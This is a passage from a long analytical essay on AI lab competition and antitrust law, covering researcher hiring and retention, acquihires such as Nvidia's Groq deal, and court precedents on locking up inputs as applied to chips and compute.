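A lab's users produce data that its rivals can't buy, because the lab doesn't want to sell it. When a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion from Cursor, an AI coding tool, Cursor gets an attempt at a real task, graded by the user, for almost no money. In September 2025, it reported that training on these decisions had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. A lab may therefore have reason to sell subscriptions below cost, because it also gets data that a later entrant won't have.

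The advantage a lab gets from its users' data has limits. Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on business customers' data by default, and those customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Consumers can opt out of having their data used for training. Many use more than one chatbot, so rivals can collect similar data from the same people.

Google has a further advantage in YouTube. Creators who upload videos there have to let Google use them, including for AI training, while YouTube's policies bar other AI developers from training on them. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was favouring its own models unfairly. If the Commission found that this broke the law, it could order Google to open the videos to rivals. Google would still be able to use the videos itself, whereas a regulator could not give rivals a company's chips or power without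 taking them away from that company.

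## Hiring and holding researchers

When a lab hires a rival's researcher, both labs end up with the know-how, because the researcher and the colleagues who stayed all remember what worked at the old lab. Chips differ in this respect, since a rival can't use the ones another lab has taken. Researchers can also resign, and they produce much less if their employer gives them too little compute for their experiments.

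Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B because of a training method that 20 of its people understand. If one of them joins B, A still has 19 people who can use the method, and B may close much of the gap. The researcher can't legally take confidential documents, but will still remember which experiments failed. If A instead hires one of B's researchers, it gets a capable employee but probably learns little that it didn't already know. Hiring from rivals therefore tends to help followers catch up more than it helps a leader pull away.

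Compute also affects a lab's ability to hire. If a lab with 500 researchers and 50,000 research chips hires another 250 researchers without adding chips, each researcher's share falls from 100 chips to 67. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits wanted to manage as few people and have as many processors as possible. A lab that signs early for compute can therefore recruit more easily. Researchers hired just to be kept idle would soon leave.

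### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their staff for a new unit under Alexandr Wang, who had just arrived from Scale AI. Most of the best-known pay figures came from rivals or unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior roles had attracted offers of that size, and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, denied getting such a bonus.

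The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer from Meta of about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that account inaccurate. Tulloch turned Meta down at first but joined in October 2025. Meta's own disclosures were less specific. Its finance chief told investors in July 2025 that technical hiring would make pay the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026.

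Meta's reported package for Deitke comes to $62.5 million a year. A researcher who made OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute 0.33% more productive would earn that back, so pay on this scale doesn't show that Meta wanted to deprive its rivals of researchers.

Meta's offers were better at attracting researchers than at keeping them. Two researchers Meta had recruited from OpenAI went back within weeks, according to Wired, and Axios reported a year later that several prized recruits had left. Program on Negotiation's *Employment Negotiations* quotes a New York Times report that blamed a grueling pace and infighting among team leaders.

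### Unvested shares

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, so a rival has to make up for that loss before its offer leaves the employee better off.

This hold grows stronger when the share price rises. In July 2026, Nvidia employees had 168 million unvested shares. These were worth about $20 billion when granted, and over $37 billion at the $5.4 trillion market value that Wallstreetcn's *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查* (2026) gave for Nvidia in September. In the six months to July, employees lost only about 3% of their promised shares through departures and other cancellations. Nvidia's shares have done unusually well, though, and a fall in the price would weaken its hold on staff just as quickly.

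A richer company can recruit researchers by compensating them for the unvested shares they would forfeit by leaving their employer. Young labs can compete by offering shares that might rise faster, and Axios reports that some researchers wanted to own part of Anthropic or OpenAI before either went public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worried about recruits who came for the money. Apple has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI and has begun offering larger retention bonuses than usual, according to Fast Company Middle East.

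Competition for staff can also weaken the terms labs use to retain them. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped the rule that new employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. This made its offers more attractive, but it also let new employees leave within six months and keep the shares that had vested.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. In *Asset Marketing Systems, Inc. v. Gagnon* (Proskauer, 2008), for example, a company hired seven of a software contractor's 12 employees, and a federal appeals court held that the employees' non-competes were unenforceable. Since 2024, the rule has also applied to non-competes signed in other states.

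California employers still have some protection. A lab can sue a former employee who takes trade secrets. It can also hire people for a fixed term. Littler's *California and Ninth Circuit Competitors Beware* explains that a rival is easier to sue for persuading someone to break such a contract than for recruiting staff who are free to leave at any time. Labs can't safely agree to stop hiring each other's staff. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s and later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

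In April 2024, the FTC adopted a rule banning almost all non-competes nationwide, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, so non-compete law still varies by state.

British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used them on some of its British staff, typically six months for researchers working on Gemini and up to a year for senior people, who stayed on the payroll. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Later that year, the British government published options for reform, including a ban.

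Paid leave of this kind resembles a naked exclusionary right, because the lab pays someone not to work for its rivals and gets no work in return. It also has the ordinary purpose of protecting secrets, since a researcher's knowledge of unreleased models loses much of its value in a year. But it also denies rivals the researcher's general skill for that year. A year's leave on a salary of $2 million costs far less than Meta reportedly paid to hire one leading researcher.

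There is some evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors in Michigan then changed jobs about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialities, which many AI researchers probably have.

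### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

A large company can also get a whole team at once by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its leaders, without buying the start-up. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) notes that people sometimes call this a "reverse acquihire".

| Start-up and buyer | Price | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | A company that turned to selling AI to businesses |
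| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | A popular chatbot app, which gave up training its own large models |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and about 40 others | A coding product and about 250 staff, which Cognition bought within days |
| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion | The founder, the president and about 90% of staff | A cloud service under a new chief executive |

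Microsoft's payment included $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum. The same think tank describes a similar deal in which Amazon hired the founders of Adept and about two-thirds of its employees.

Inflection and Character.AI both stopped competing to build the most capable models after these deals. They might have stopped anyway, because they had to pay for compute out of small revenues. 虎嗅网's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) says high running costs were holding Character.AI back even though its app was popular. Hiring a start-up's team does little harm to competition if the start-up was about to run out of money. Investors who expect such an exit may also be more willing to fund the next start-up.

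Groq is a harder case because it was still growing. It designs chips for inference (running trained models), and it had raised $750 million at a valuation of nearly $7 billion a few months before its deal with Nvidia. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that the deal was effectively an acquisition. Other companies can still license Groq's technology, but its inventors now work for Nvidia. The senators also cited a report that the deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq about using its chips. OpenAI later agreed to take 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

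Nvidia's accounts suggest that it paid mostly for the team and its prospects. Of the $17 billion, it assigned $2.5 billion to technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets, and it includes the value of a trained workforce. American accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia seems to have treated the deal as an acquisition in its accounts. Merger law uses a different test for what counts as an acquisition.

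Early reports put the price at $20 billion. The difference may partly be pay for future work, because Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Groq employees who moved to Nvidia would exchange their unvested shares for Nvidia stock that vests over time. The deal therefore gave them a reason to stay at Nvidia as well as to join.

### How merger authorities treat these deals

American companies must report mergers worth more than a set threshold ($133.9 million in 2026) and wait for clearance. Regulators have generally treated an exclusive licence as a purchase that may need reporting, but not a non-exclusive licence or hiring. A buyer can therefore avoid a filing by leaving the start-up free to license its technology to others, even if the buyer hires the people needed to make that technology worth licensing.

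An existing rule tells regulators to ignore any device that companies use to avoid the reporting requirement and to look at the substance of the deal. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using talent acquisitions to escape review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). By March, the agency's top antitrust official thought these deals looked designed solely for that purpose, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had become better at finding them before they closed. The agency was still studying whether its powers were sufficient.

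The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq since shortly after its announcement, according to a New York Times report summarised by Reuters in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger, although Groq still exists and its licence doesn't transfer control.

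A fine for failing to report the deal would hardly deter Nvidia. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $14 million for the period from the announcement to the New York Times report, which is less than 0.1% of the price. Reversing such a deal is also harder than ordering a company to sell a factory, because a court can't make engineers go back to their old employer.

European authorities have decided that hiring a team can count as a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team was a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the hiring a merger, then dropped the case when the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests.

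In August 2026, Nvidia was planning to pay $6 billion to license models from Poolside, an AI lab, invest another $1 billion and hire more than 100 of its staff, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

### Hiring people to deny them to a rival

American courts call it predatory hiring when a company with monopoly power hires people to keep them from a competitor rather than to use their skills. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), which the court believed was the first reported antitrust case of its kind. Both companies sold versions of NASTRAN, an engineering program developed by NASA. MacNeal-Schwendler had about 90% of the market and Universal Analytics about 5%.

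In 1986 and 1987, MacNeal-Schwendler hired five of the six key technical employees of its rival, Universal Analytics (UAI). Training a replacement for each took about two years. UAI had a MacNeal-Schwendler memo that began with an instruction to throw it away. In it, an executive recommended one of the hires partly because "we wound UAI again".

Universal Analytics still lost without a trial. The court said a plaintiff could prove predatory hiring by showing that the employer hired people to harm a competitor without helping itself, or that it clearly left them unused. The plaintiff might also succeed by showing that the employer intended to pay them more than it could reasonably expect to earn from their work. The memo showed only that hurting Universal Analytics was a secondary motive. The five employees had approached MacNeal-Schwendler themselves. It put them all to work in their specialities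 at once, raised their pay by no more than 20%, and left them free to return.

An AI company would find this test even easier to pass. Researchers are rarely idle at a lab that has compute, and using a large training budget slightly better can justify a very high salary. A lab is also unlikely to have 90% of its market. Nvidia comes closer to that share in its own market, but in March 2026, less than three months after the Groq deal, it announced a processor based on Groq's technology, which is good evidence that it wanted to use what it had bought. Merger law would be a better way to challenge such a deal, since a merger can be illegal for weakening competition even if the buyer puts everyone to work.

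No court appears to have decided a predatory-hiring claim between AI companies. The companies have usually sued over secrets and broken promises. Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that OpenAI hired xAI staff to get its source code and its methods for launching data centres. This is nearly the opposite of predatory hiring, because xAI alleges that OpenAI wanted to use what the employees knew. Apple sued OpenAI on similar grounds in July 2026. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple employees was legal in California, but that using confidential documents they had taken would be a problem.

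Palantir, a data-analysis company, has had more success enforcing its contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026) reports that a federal judge found that two former employees who now run the start-up Percepta AI had probably broken promises not to recruit Palantir's staff, and blocked them from trying to recruit more.

### Who gains and who loses staff

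The best-known figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way (Fortune, 2025). The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to one. SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

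The ratios may exaggerate Anthropic's appeal if they aren't adjusted for the size of each lab. Suppose a lab with 4,000 employees and one with 1,000 each lose 1% of their staff to the other. The larger lab loses 40 people and the smaller one 10, a ratio of four to one, even though employees at both are equally likely to leave. The retention figures avoid this problem, but they predate Meta's campaign.

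Even Google, with far more money than most labs, has struggled to hold its best-known researchers. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most large language models, left in 2021 to found Character.AI. He returned through the 2024 deal, in which Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and a team. After 22 months, he moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). The Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic at about the same time.

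It is hard to tell how much such departures slow a lab. In 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and head of research, but it released its first reasoning models that year and GPT-5 the next. Most of the researchers who wrote Meta's first Llama paper had left by the time Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. Their departures may have weakened Meta's models, or they may have left because Meta was already falling behind.

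Sudden deaths among academic scientists provide cleaner evidence because they are unrelated to how well the scientists' colleagues are doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly produced 5% to 8% less research afterwards, adjusted for quality. A loss of that size would hurt a lab but probably wouldn't erase a long lead, although a researcher who resigns can also help a competitor.

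The most damaging departures may be those of people who start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Their leaving didn't visibly slow OpenAI, which went on to release ChatGPT, but they built one of its strongest rivals. Jonathan Ross worked on Google's TPU before founding Groq. California makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce non-competes, and no lab can prevent them by reserving chips.

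New labs also struggle to keep their founders together. By August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines had left within a year, and the latest, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Even if an established lab can't stop people from leaving, it can hire them back before their new company becomes a serious rival.

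## What antitrust courts have said about locking up inputs

Courts have not yet ruled on a contract that ties up chips, compute or power for an AI lab. The best guide to how they would rule is their decisions on older inputs, such as hydroelectric power, drug ingredients, coal and logs.

Most of the American cases rest on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, and a company acting alone can violate it. To prove an attempt, a plaintiff must show an intent to control prices or destroy competition, exclusionary conduct, and a dangerous probability of success. The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute. The Clayton Act of 1914 has a stricter rule on exclusive dealing, but it covers only sellers of goods who stop their customers from buying elsewhere.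 The rule is of little use against exclusive cloud computing contracts, because cloud computing is a service, or against a supplier that refuses to serve a lab's rivals, because the supplier is restricting its own sales.

### Alcoa's covenants and its new capacity

Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, and water power was usually the cheapest source. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Alcoa began buying power under contract in 1895 or earlier. In at least three of these contracts, the power company promised not to supply anyone else for making aluminium, so rivals couldn't buy even the electricity Alcoa didn't need. The government sued in May 1912, and three weeks later Alcoa accepted a decree that declared several of its restrictive covenants unlawful. Alcoa did not tell the government about several other water-power covenants.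 It later said it had forgotten them, and the trial judge believed it.

Despite the decree and the expiry of its last important patent in 1909, Alcoa was still the only company making new aluminium in the United States when the government sued again in 1937. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion, put its share of the market at over 90%. Its American plants' output of aluminium had grown from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934.

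Alcoa said it had grown by being good at its business. Judge Learned Hand was willing to assume this but still found that Alcoa had broken the law. He wrote that nothing had compelled it to "keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He could think of no more effective way to exclude newcomers than to face each one with capacity already in place. Because Alcoa had a monopoly and meant to keep it, the government did not have to prove any more specific intent.

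Hand was much more lenient toward companies that buy inputs early. The government also accused Alcoa of buying up bauxite (aluminium ore) and water-power sites to keep them from others. Hand said these purchases were "innocent" if Alcoa honestly believed it would need what it bought. Alcoa's chairman had testified for seven weeks, and the trial judge had believed him. Alcoa had left some of the water power unused, but Hand thought this was weak evidence of a plan to block rivals because Alcoa's output had grown so fast.

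He also excused a purchase that had probably deprived a rival of supply. In the early 1920s, Ford wanted its own source of aluminium, and an intermediary obtained an option on a Norwegian producer. Alcoa then bought half of that producer, saying it wanted to compete with German companies abroad. The court accepted this and noted that the government had not shown that Ford lacked alternatives.

In a 1946 case against the big tobacco companies, the U.S. Supreme Court approved Hand's Alcoa opinion and said a monopoly can be unlawful if the company has the power to exclude competitors, even if it hasn't used that power. Critics complained that this left a successful company with no safe course. *Alcoa v. U.S* (Smith, 2006) quotes an Alcoa lawyer who said that if the company had sat back and taken its profits, Hand would have condemned it for failing to develop the market.

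### Two drug companies that tied up ingredients

In 1997, the drug company Mylan made generic versions of two anti-anxiety drugs, lorazepam and clorazepate. It bought the active ingredients from an Italian manufacturer, Profarmaco, which also supplied Mylan's competitors. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that Mylan obtained exclusive ten-year rights to both ingredients in the United States by offering Profarmaco and its distributor a share of its profits on the tablets. Profarmaco had been supplying over 90% of the lorazepam ingredient and all of the clorazepate ingredient that American generic manufacturers used.

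Mylan also offered a share of its profits to the distributor of the only other lorazepam ingredient. Mylan couldn't use that ingredient itself without regulatory approval to change suppliers, which took about 18 months on average. It was therefore offering to buy a naked exclusionary right, meaning that it would pay only to keep the ingredient from its rivals. The distributor refused, partly because it feared breaking antitrust law, but told Mylan that it would be the best partner Mylan ever had. The distributor then raised the price of its ingredient by about 19,000%. This is an extreme case of Krattenmaker and Salop's "Frankenstein monster", in which suppliers outside an exclusive deal raise their prices.

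Early in 1998, Mylan raised the price of a 500-tablet bottle of clorazepate from $11.36 to $377 and a bottle of lorazepam from $7.30 to about $190. Its costs had not risen significantly, and its competitors matched the new prices. The FTC argued that if Mylan had been worried about its supply, it could have contracted for all the ingredient it needed and left the supplier free to sell to others.

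Mylan settled in 2000 without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC announced that Mylan would pay $100 million, then the largest monetary settlement in the agency's history, plus $47 million for related claims and lawyers' fees. The settlement barred Mylan and its suppliers from making anticompetitive exclusive deals on any active ingredient for ten years, and from making any exclusive deals on the ingredients for these two drugs for five years.

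Vyera, a company founded by Martin Shkreli, used a similar plan and lost at trial. In 2015, it bought the American rights to Daraprim, the only approved drug for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, and raised the price from $17.50 a tablet to $750. Generic manufacturers could have undercut that price, but they needed the active ingredient and Daraprim tablets to compare with their own versions. Vyera restricted its distributors so that competitors couldn't get the tablets, and signed exclusive agreements with two makers of the ingredient.

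Vyera used the ingredient from only one of these two suppliers. According to the FTC (2020), it never bought any from the other, an Indian company called RL Fine, or completed the regulatory work needed to use RL Fine's product. Vyera signed its agreement with RL Fine after learning that several generic companies were working with that supplier.

In January 2022, a federal judge found Shkreli liable. She held that the two supply agreements and the restrictions on distributors had greatly raised the barriers to generic competition (Gibson Dunn, *Federal Court Imposes Penalties on Former CEO and Large Shareholder*), and she called the conduct "flagrant and reckless" (Network for Public Health Law, *FTC, et al. v. Vyera, et al*). She found that the scheme delayed generic versions by at least 18 months and earned at least $64.6 million in excess profits (Midpage, *Federal Trade Commission v.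 Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC*, 2022). She ordered Shkreli to give up that sum and banned him from the industry for life.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Shkreli* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in a ruling that does not bind later courts. Shkreli's appeal challenged the penalties, so the judges did not need to examine the supply agreements closely. The trial judge had ruled on the scheme as a whole, so it is hard to say whether the payments to RL Fine would have been unlawful on their own.

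Both companies benefited from drug regulation, which makes it slow to change ingredient suppliers. A lab that moves to a new kind of chip has to rewrite software, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval and can run old and new chips side by side. A plaintiff using these cases against an AI company would need evidence of how long switching takes.

### Cases that protect large buyers

In the 1950s, a Florida electricity company agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one group of suppliers for 20 years. The suppliers backed out before the first delivery, saying the contract broke antitrust law, and two lower courts agreed. In *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the electricity company.

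The result depended on how the judges defined the market. At its peak, the power station would burn more coal than everyone else in peninsular Florida combined. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that about 700 producers elsewhere could supply that kind of coal, and that the contract covered no more than 1% of their output. The Court said an exclusive contract is unlawful only if it probably shuts competitors out of a substantial share of the relevant market. It did not regard 20 years as too long for a public utility, which needs a steady supply of fuel.

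Tampa Electric's contract shut out other sellers of coal. If a lab's contract shut out other buyers, a court would have to ask what share of supply it closed to them. The coal suppliers also tried to get out of their contract by arguing that it violated antitrust law, and a cloud provider that had promised a lab compute too cheaply might do the same.

Later courts have looked closely at how easily the parties can end an exclusive contract. In *Omega v. Gilbarco* (1997), the Ninth Circuit upheld a petrol-pump maker's exclusive deals with distributors largely because most of the distributors could leave on 60 days' notice. Many American courts also look at whether a contract closes off at least 40% of the market, although they treat this figure as a rough guide.

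| Case | What the contract tied up | Share of the market | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa Electric | Coal for one power station | No more than 1% | 20 years | Lawful |
| Omega | Distributors of petrol pumps | 38% | A year, or 60 days' notice | Lawful |
| Mylan, lorazepam | The active ingredient | Over 90% | 10 years | Settled |
| Mylan, clorazepate | The active ingredient | 100% | 10 years | Settled |

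A company that builds ahead of demand also has a good defence, thanks to a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Around 1970, the chemical company DuPont had much lower costs than its rivals because it could use a cheap ore that they couldn't. In 1972, it decided to build enough capacity to take nearly all the growth in demand, and expected its market share to rise from 30% to perhaps 65% by 1985. FTC lawyers argued that the plan as a whole was an attempt to monopolise.

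The FTC's commissioners dismissed the case, although they accepted much of what the agency's lawyers said about DuPont's motives. The FTC (1980) found that DuPont had tried to set prices that would discourage rivals from expanding, and knew that its plans would leave them little room to grow. But it also found that DuPont's new plant matched reasonable forecasts of demand and was no bigger than efficient production required. The commissioners thought that making DuPont build a smaller plant would penalise it for having better technology. They also judged the forecasts by what DuPont knew in 1972, even though Americans used about as much of the pigment in 1977 as in 1972.

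The commissioners also indicated that the result might have been different if DuPont had built excess capacity, priced below cost, made false announcements about its plans or tried to lock up its customers with contracts. They distinguished DuPont's case from that of Alcoa, which had 90% of its market and had repeatedly added capacity over many years. They pointed out that Hand never said whether Alcoa's additions had exceeded what it needed to meet demand.

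In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co.* (2007), the sawmill Ross-Simmons claimed that Weyerhaeuser, a much larger competitor, had put it out of business by bidding up the price of logs. By 2001, Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the region, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc*. It had also invested more than $75 million in its mills during the 1990s and was producing more lumber. Ross-Simmons won about $79 million at trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award.

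The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) said a plaintiff must show that the high bids led the buyer to sell its own product below cost, and that the buyer would probably recover its losses later by using its power over suppliers. The justices noted that a company might bid high for many innocent reasons, such as protecting itself against a future shortage. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Predatory Bidding Case* concludes that plaintiffs will now find it very hard to win such cases.

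A lab could profit from overbuying without failing this test. In the earlier example of profitable overbuying, lab A's extra revenue exceeded its extra costs from the start, so it had no losses to recover. The justices were imagining a buyer that loses money at first and later pays its suppliers less. A lab is more likely to gain by charging its customers more or by keeping its lead.

### Where the line falls

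A company runs a much greater legal risk if it pays a supplier to refuse its rivals than if it places a very large order. Alcoa's covenants and the drug companies' exclusive rights covered supplies that the buyer did not need. Courts have usually excused companies that bought more than they needed if they could give a believable business reason. The Ninth Circuit's test for predatory hiring is similar, since it depends largely on whether the employer puts the people it hires to work.

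In 1986, Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a company for buying inputs it used itself. A jury later condemned Weyerhaeuser for this and an appeals court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court's ruling seems to have left no such condemnation standing in the United States. Judge Hand did condemn Alcoa for building smelters that it used, but his ruling was about capacity to make the finished product, and he cleared Alcoa of buying up too much ore and power.

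Buying an input and not using it is much riskier. In the 1946 tobacco case, the three biggest cigarette makers had bought large amounts of cheap leaf just as makers of low-priced cigarettes were starting to need it. They never explained what they had done with it, and their own brands still used more expensive tobacco. The Supreme Court treated this as evidence of a conspiracy and upheld their convictions.

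Plaintiffs may be able to avoid the Weyerhaeuser test by describing the conduct differently. Salop, in *The Raising Rivals’ Cost Foreclosure Paradigm, Conditional Pricing Practices*, observes that courts apply different rules to predatory pricing and foreclosure, and that which rules apply can depend on what the plaintiff alleges. A start-up lab would therefore do better to allege that a contract cut off its supply than that a rival paid too much. *Monopolizing by Conditioning* argues that courts should drop both the price-cost tests and the minimum market shares when a company makes its dealings with others conditional on how they treat its rivals.

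### A chip reservation that the buyer uses

If AMD sued Nvidia for reserving too much memory and packaging, AMD could probably show that Nvidia has monopoly power in AI chips, since Nvidia's share is above 80%. AMD would then have to show that Nvidia had done something other than buy what it needed, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that it uses nearly everything it buys.

AMD would almost certainly lose under the Weyerhaeuser test, because Nvidia's margins are so high that its production costs would have to quadruple before it sold chips at a loss. AMD could instead rely on Hand's passage about doubling capacity. It would need Nvidia's internal forecasts to show that Nvidia had ordered well beyond the demand it expected, because the DuPont decision protects a company that orders in line with its forecasts.

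AMD might find it easier to challenge the substrate lines that Kinsus is dedicating to Nvidia, if it could prove that those lines will make up a large part of the world's suitable capacity and that a supplier would otherwise have built similar lines for other customers.

A lab that filled its own data centres would face even less antitrust risk than Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that any of them had a monopoly or was close to one.

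### A reservation that stands idle

Idle capacity would give a plaintiff better evidence, but it would not be enough by itself. Courts judge the buyer by what it believed when it signed, and a lab that had ordered too much out of caution could easily explain why. The plaintiff would have to show that the lab knew it wouldn't need the capacity, that it held enough to leave rivals short, and that it had a monopoly or a dangerous probability of gaining one.

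The most convincing evidence that a lab was locking up an input would be that it could not have used what it bought. Mylan and Vyera each offered or paid money for an ingredient that regulators would not yet let them put in their tablets. In AI, a lab might pay to reserve thousands of chips that couldn't run its software.

Evidence that the lab had turned down a good price for its idle machines would also help a plaintiff. American companies can usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that stopped selling joint tickets with its smaller rival. The company wouldn't even sell the rival its lift tickets at full retail price, and the justices took this as a sign that it was giving up profit to harm the rival. If SpaceXAI took its processors back from Anthropic and left them switched off, the facts would look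 quite similar. Anthropic would still probably lose, because SpaceXAI is far from being a monopoly.

### Exclusive terms with a cloud provider

If a lab promises to use only one cloud, as OpenAI did in 2019, it shuts out other clouds. A rival cloud that sued would have to show that the lab accounted for a substantial share of the demand for AI computing and that the promise lasted long enough to matter. Microsoft could have answered in 2019 that OpenAI was a small customer. That answer would have been much weaker by 2024, but Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity over the next two years.

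If a cloud provider promises not to serve a lab's rivals, the facts are closer to those in Mylan. The plaintiff would have to prove that the promise existed, that it covered a large share of the compute a rival could use, and that customers got higher prices or worse models as a result. The court would also have to choose how to measure foreclosure. In the earlier example of exclusive contracts, counting every unit under contract gives 70%, while Krattenmaker and Salop's method gives 40%. Either figure might be high enough, unless the judge counted the more expensive suppliers as part of the market.

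As in Tampa Electric, how broadly the court defines the market could decide the case. A lab's share of all cloud services would be tiny, but it might hold a large share of the data centres that can supply a gigawatt for training in 2028. The plaintiff would argue for the narrower market and would have to show that other compute was not a workable substitute.

In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, claiming that its exclusive cloud agreement with OpenAI had restricted OpenAI's supply of compute and kept ChatGPT's price high. The claim has a plausible basis, since OpenAI did depend on how fast Microsoft was willing to add capacity. But the subscribers would have to show that OpenAI would have obtained more compute if it had been free to use other providers, at a time when every provider was short of chips.

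Elon Musk's companies X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas two months earlier. They claim that Apple gave ChatGPT an exclusive place in the iPhone's software, and that this denied other chatbots users and the data those users produce. That autumn, a judge refused to dismiss the case. By the end of 2025, neither court had ruled on whether the exclusivity was unlawful. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for a new version of its Siri assistant, which may make it harder to argue that OpenAI has exclusive access to the iPhone.

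### A letter that moves the market

OpenAI's non-binding letters to Samsung and SK hynix would be the hardest of these deals to challenge, because the companies announced no promise to refuse other buyers. A plaintiff would have to argue that the announcement itself was the exclusionary act.

The DuPont decision leaves some room for this. The FTC said it might have found DuPont liable if its announcements had been "false or grossly disproportionate" and served little purpose except to mislead and discourage competitors. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could point out that 900,000 wafers a month was far more than it could have used at the time, but would still need evidence, probably from internal messages, that OpenAI did not expect to need anything like that amount later. OpenAI could say that the letters matched its infrastructure plans, however unrealistic those were.

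The plaintiff would also have to separate the effect of the letters from other causes of rising memory prices, and show that OpenAI had a monopoly or was close to getting one. OpenAI could later cut its target without making the original announcement unlawful, since DuPont also scaled back its plant when demand was lower than expected.

### The European rule on dominant companies

European Union law has no equivalent of the American offence of attempted monopolisation. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies only to companies that are already dominant, which courts presume when a company has held more than half of a market for some time. Nvidia would probably qualify, but no AI lab clearly would. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that a dominant company meant to harm anyone, and it can object to exclusive terms that an American court might allow.

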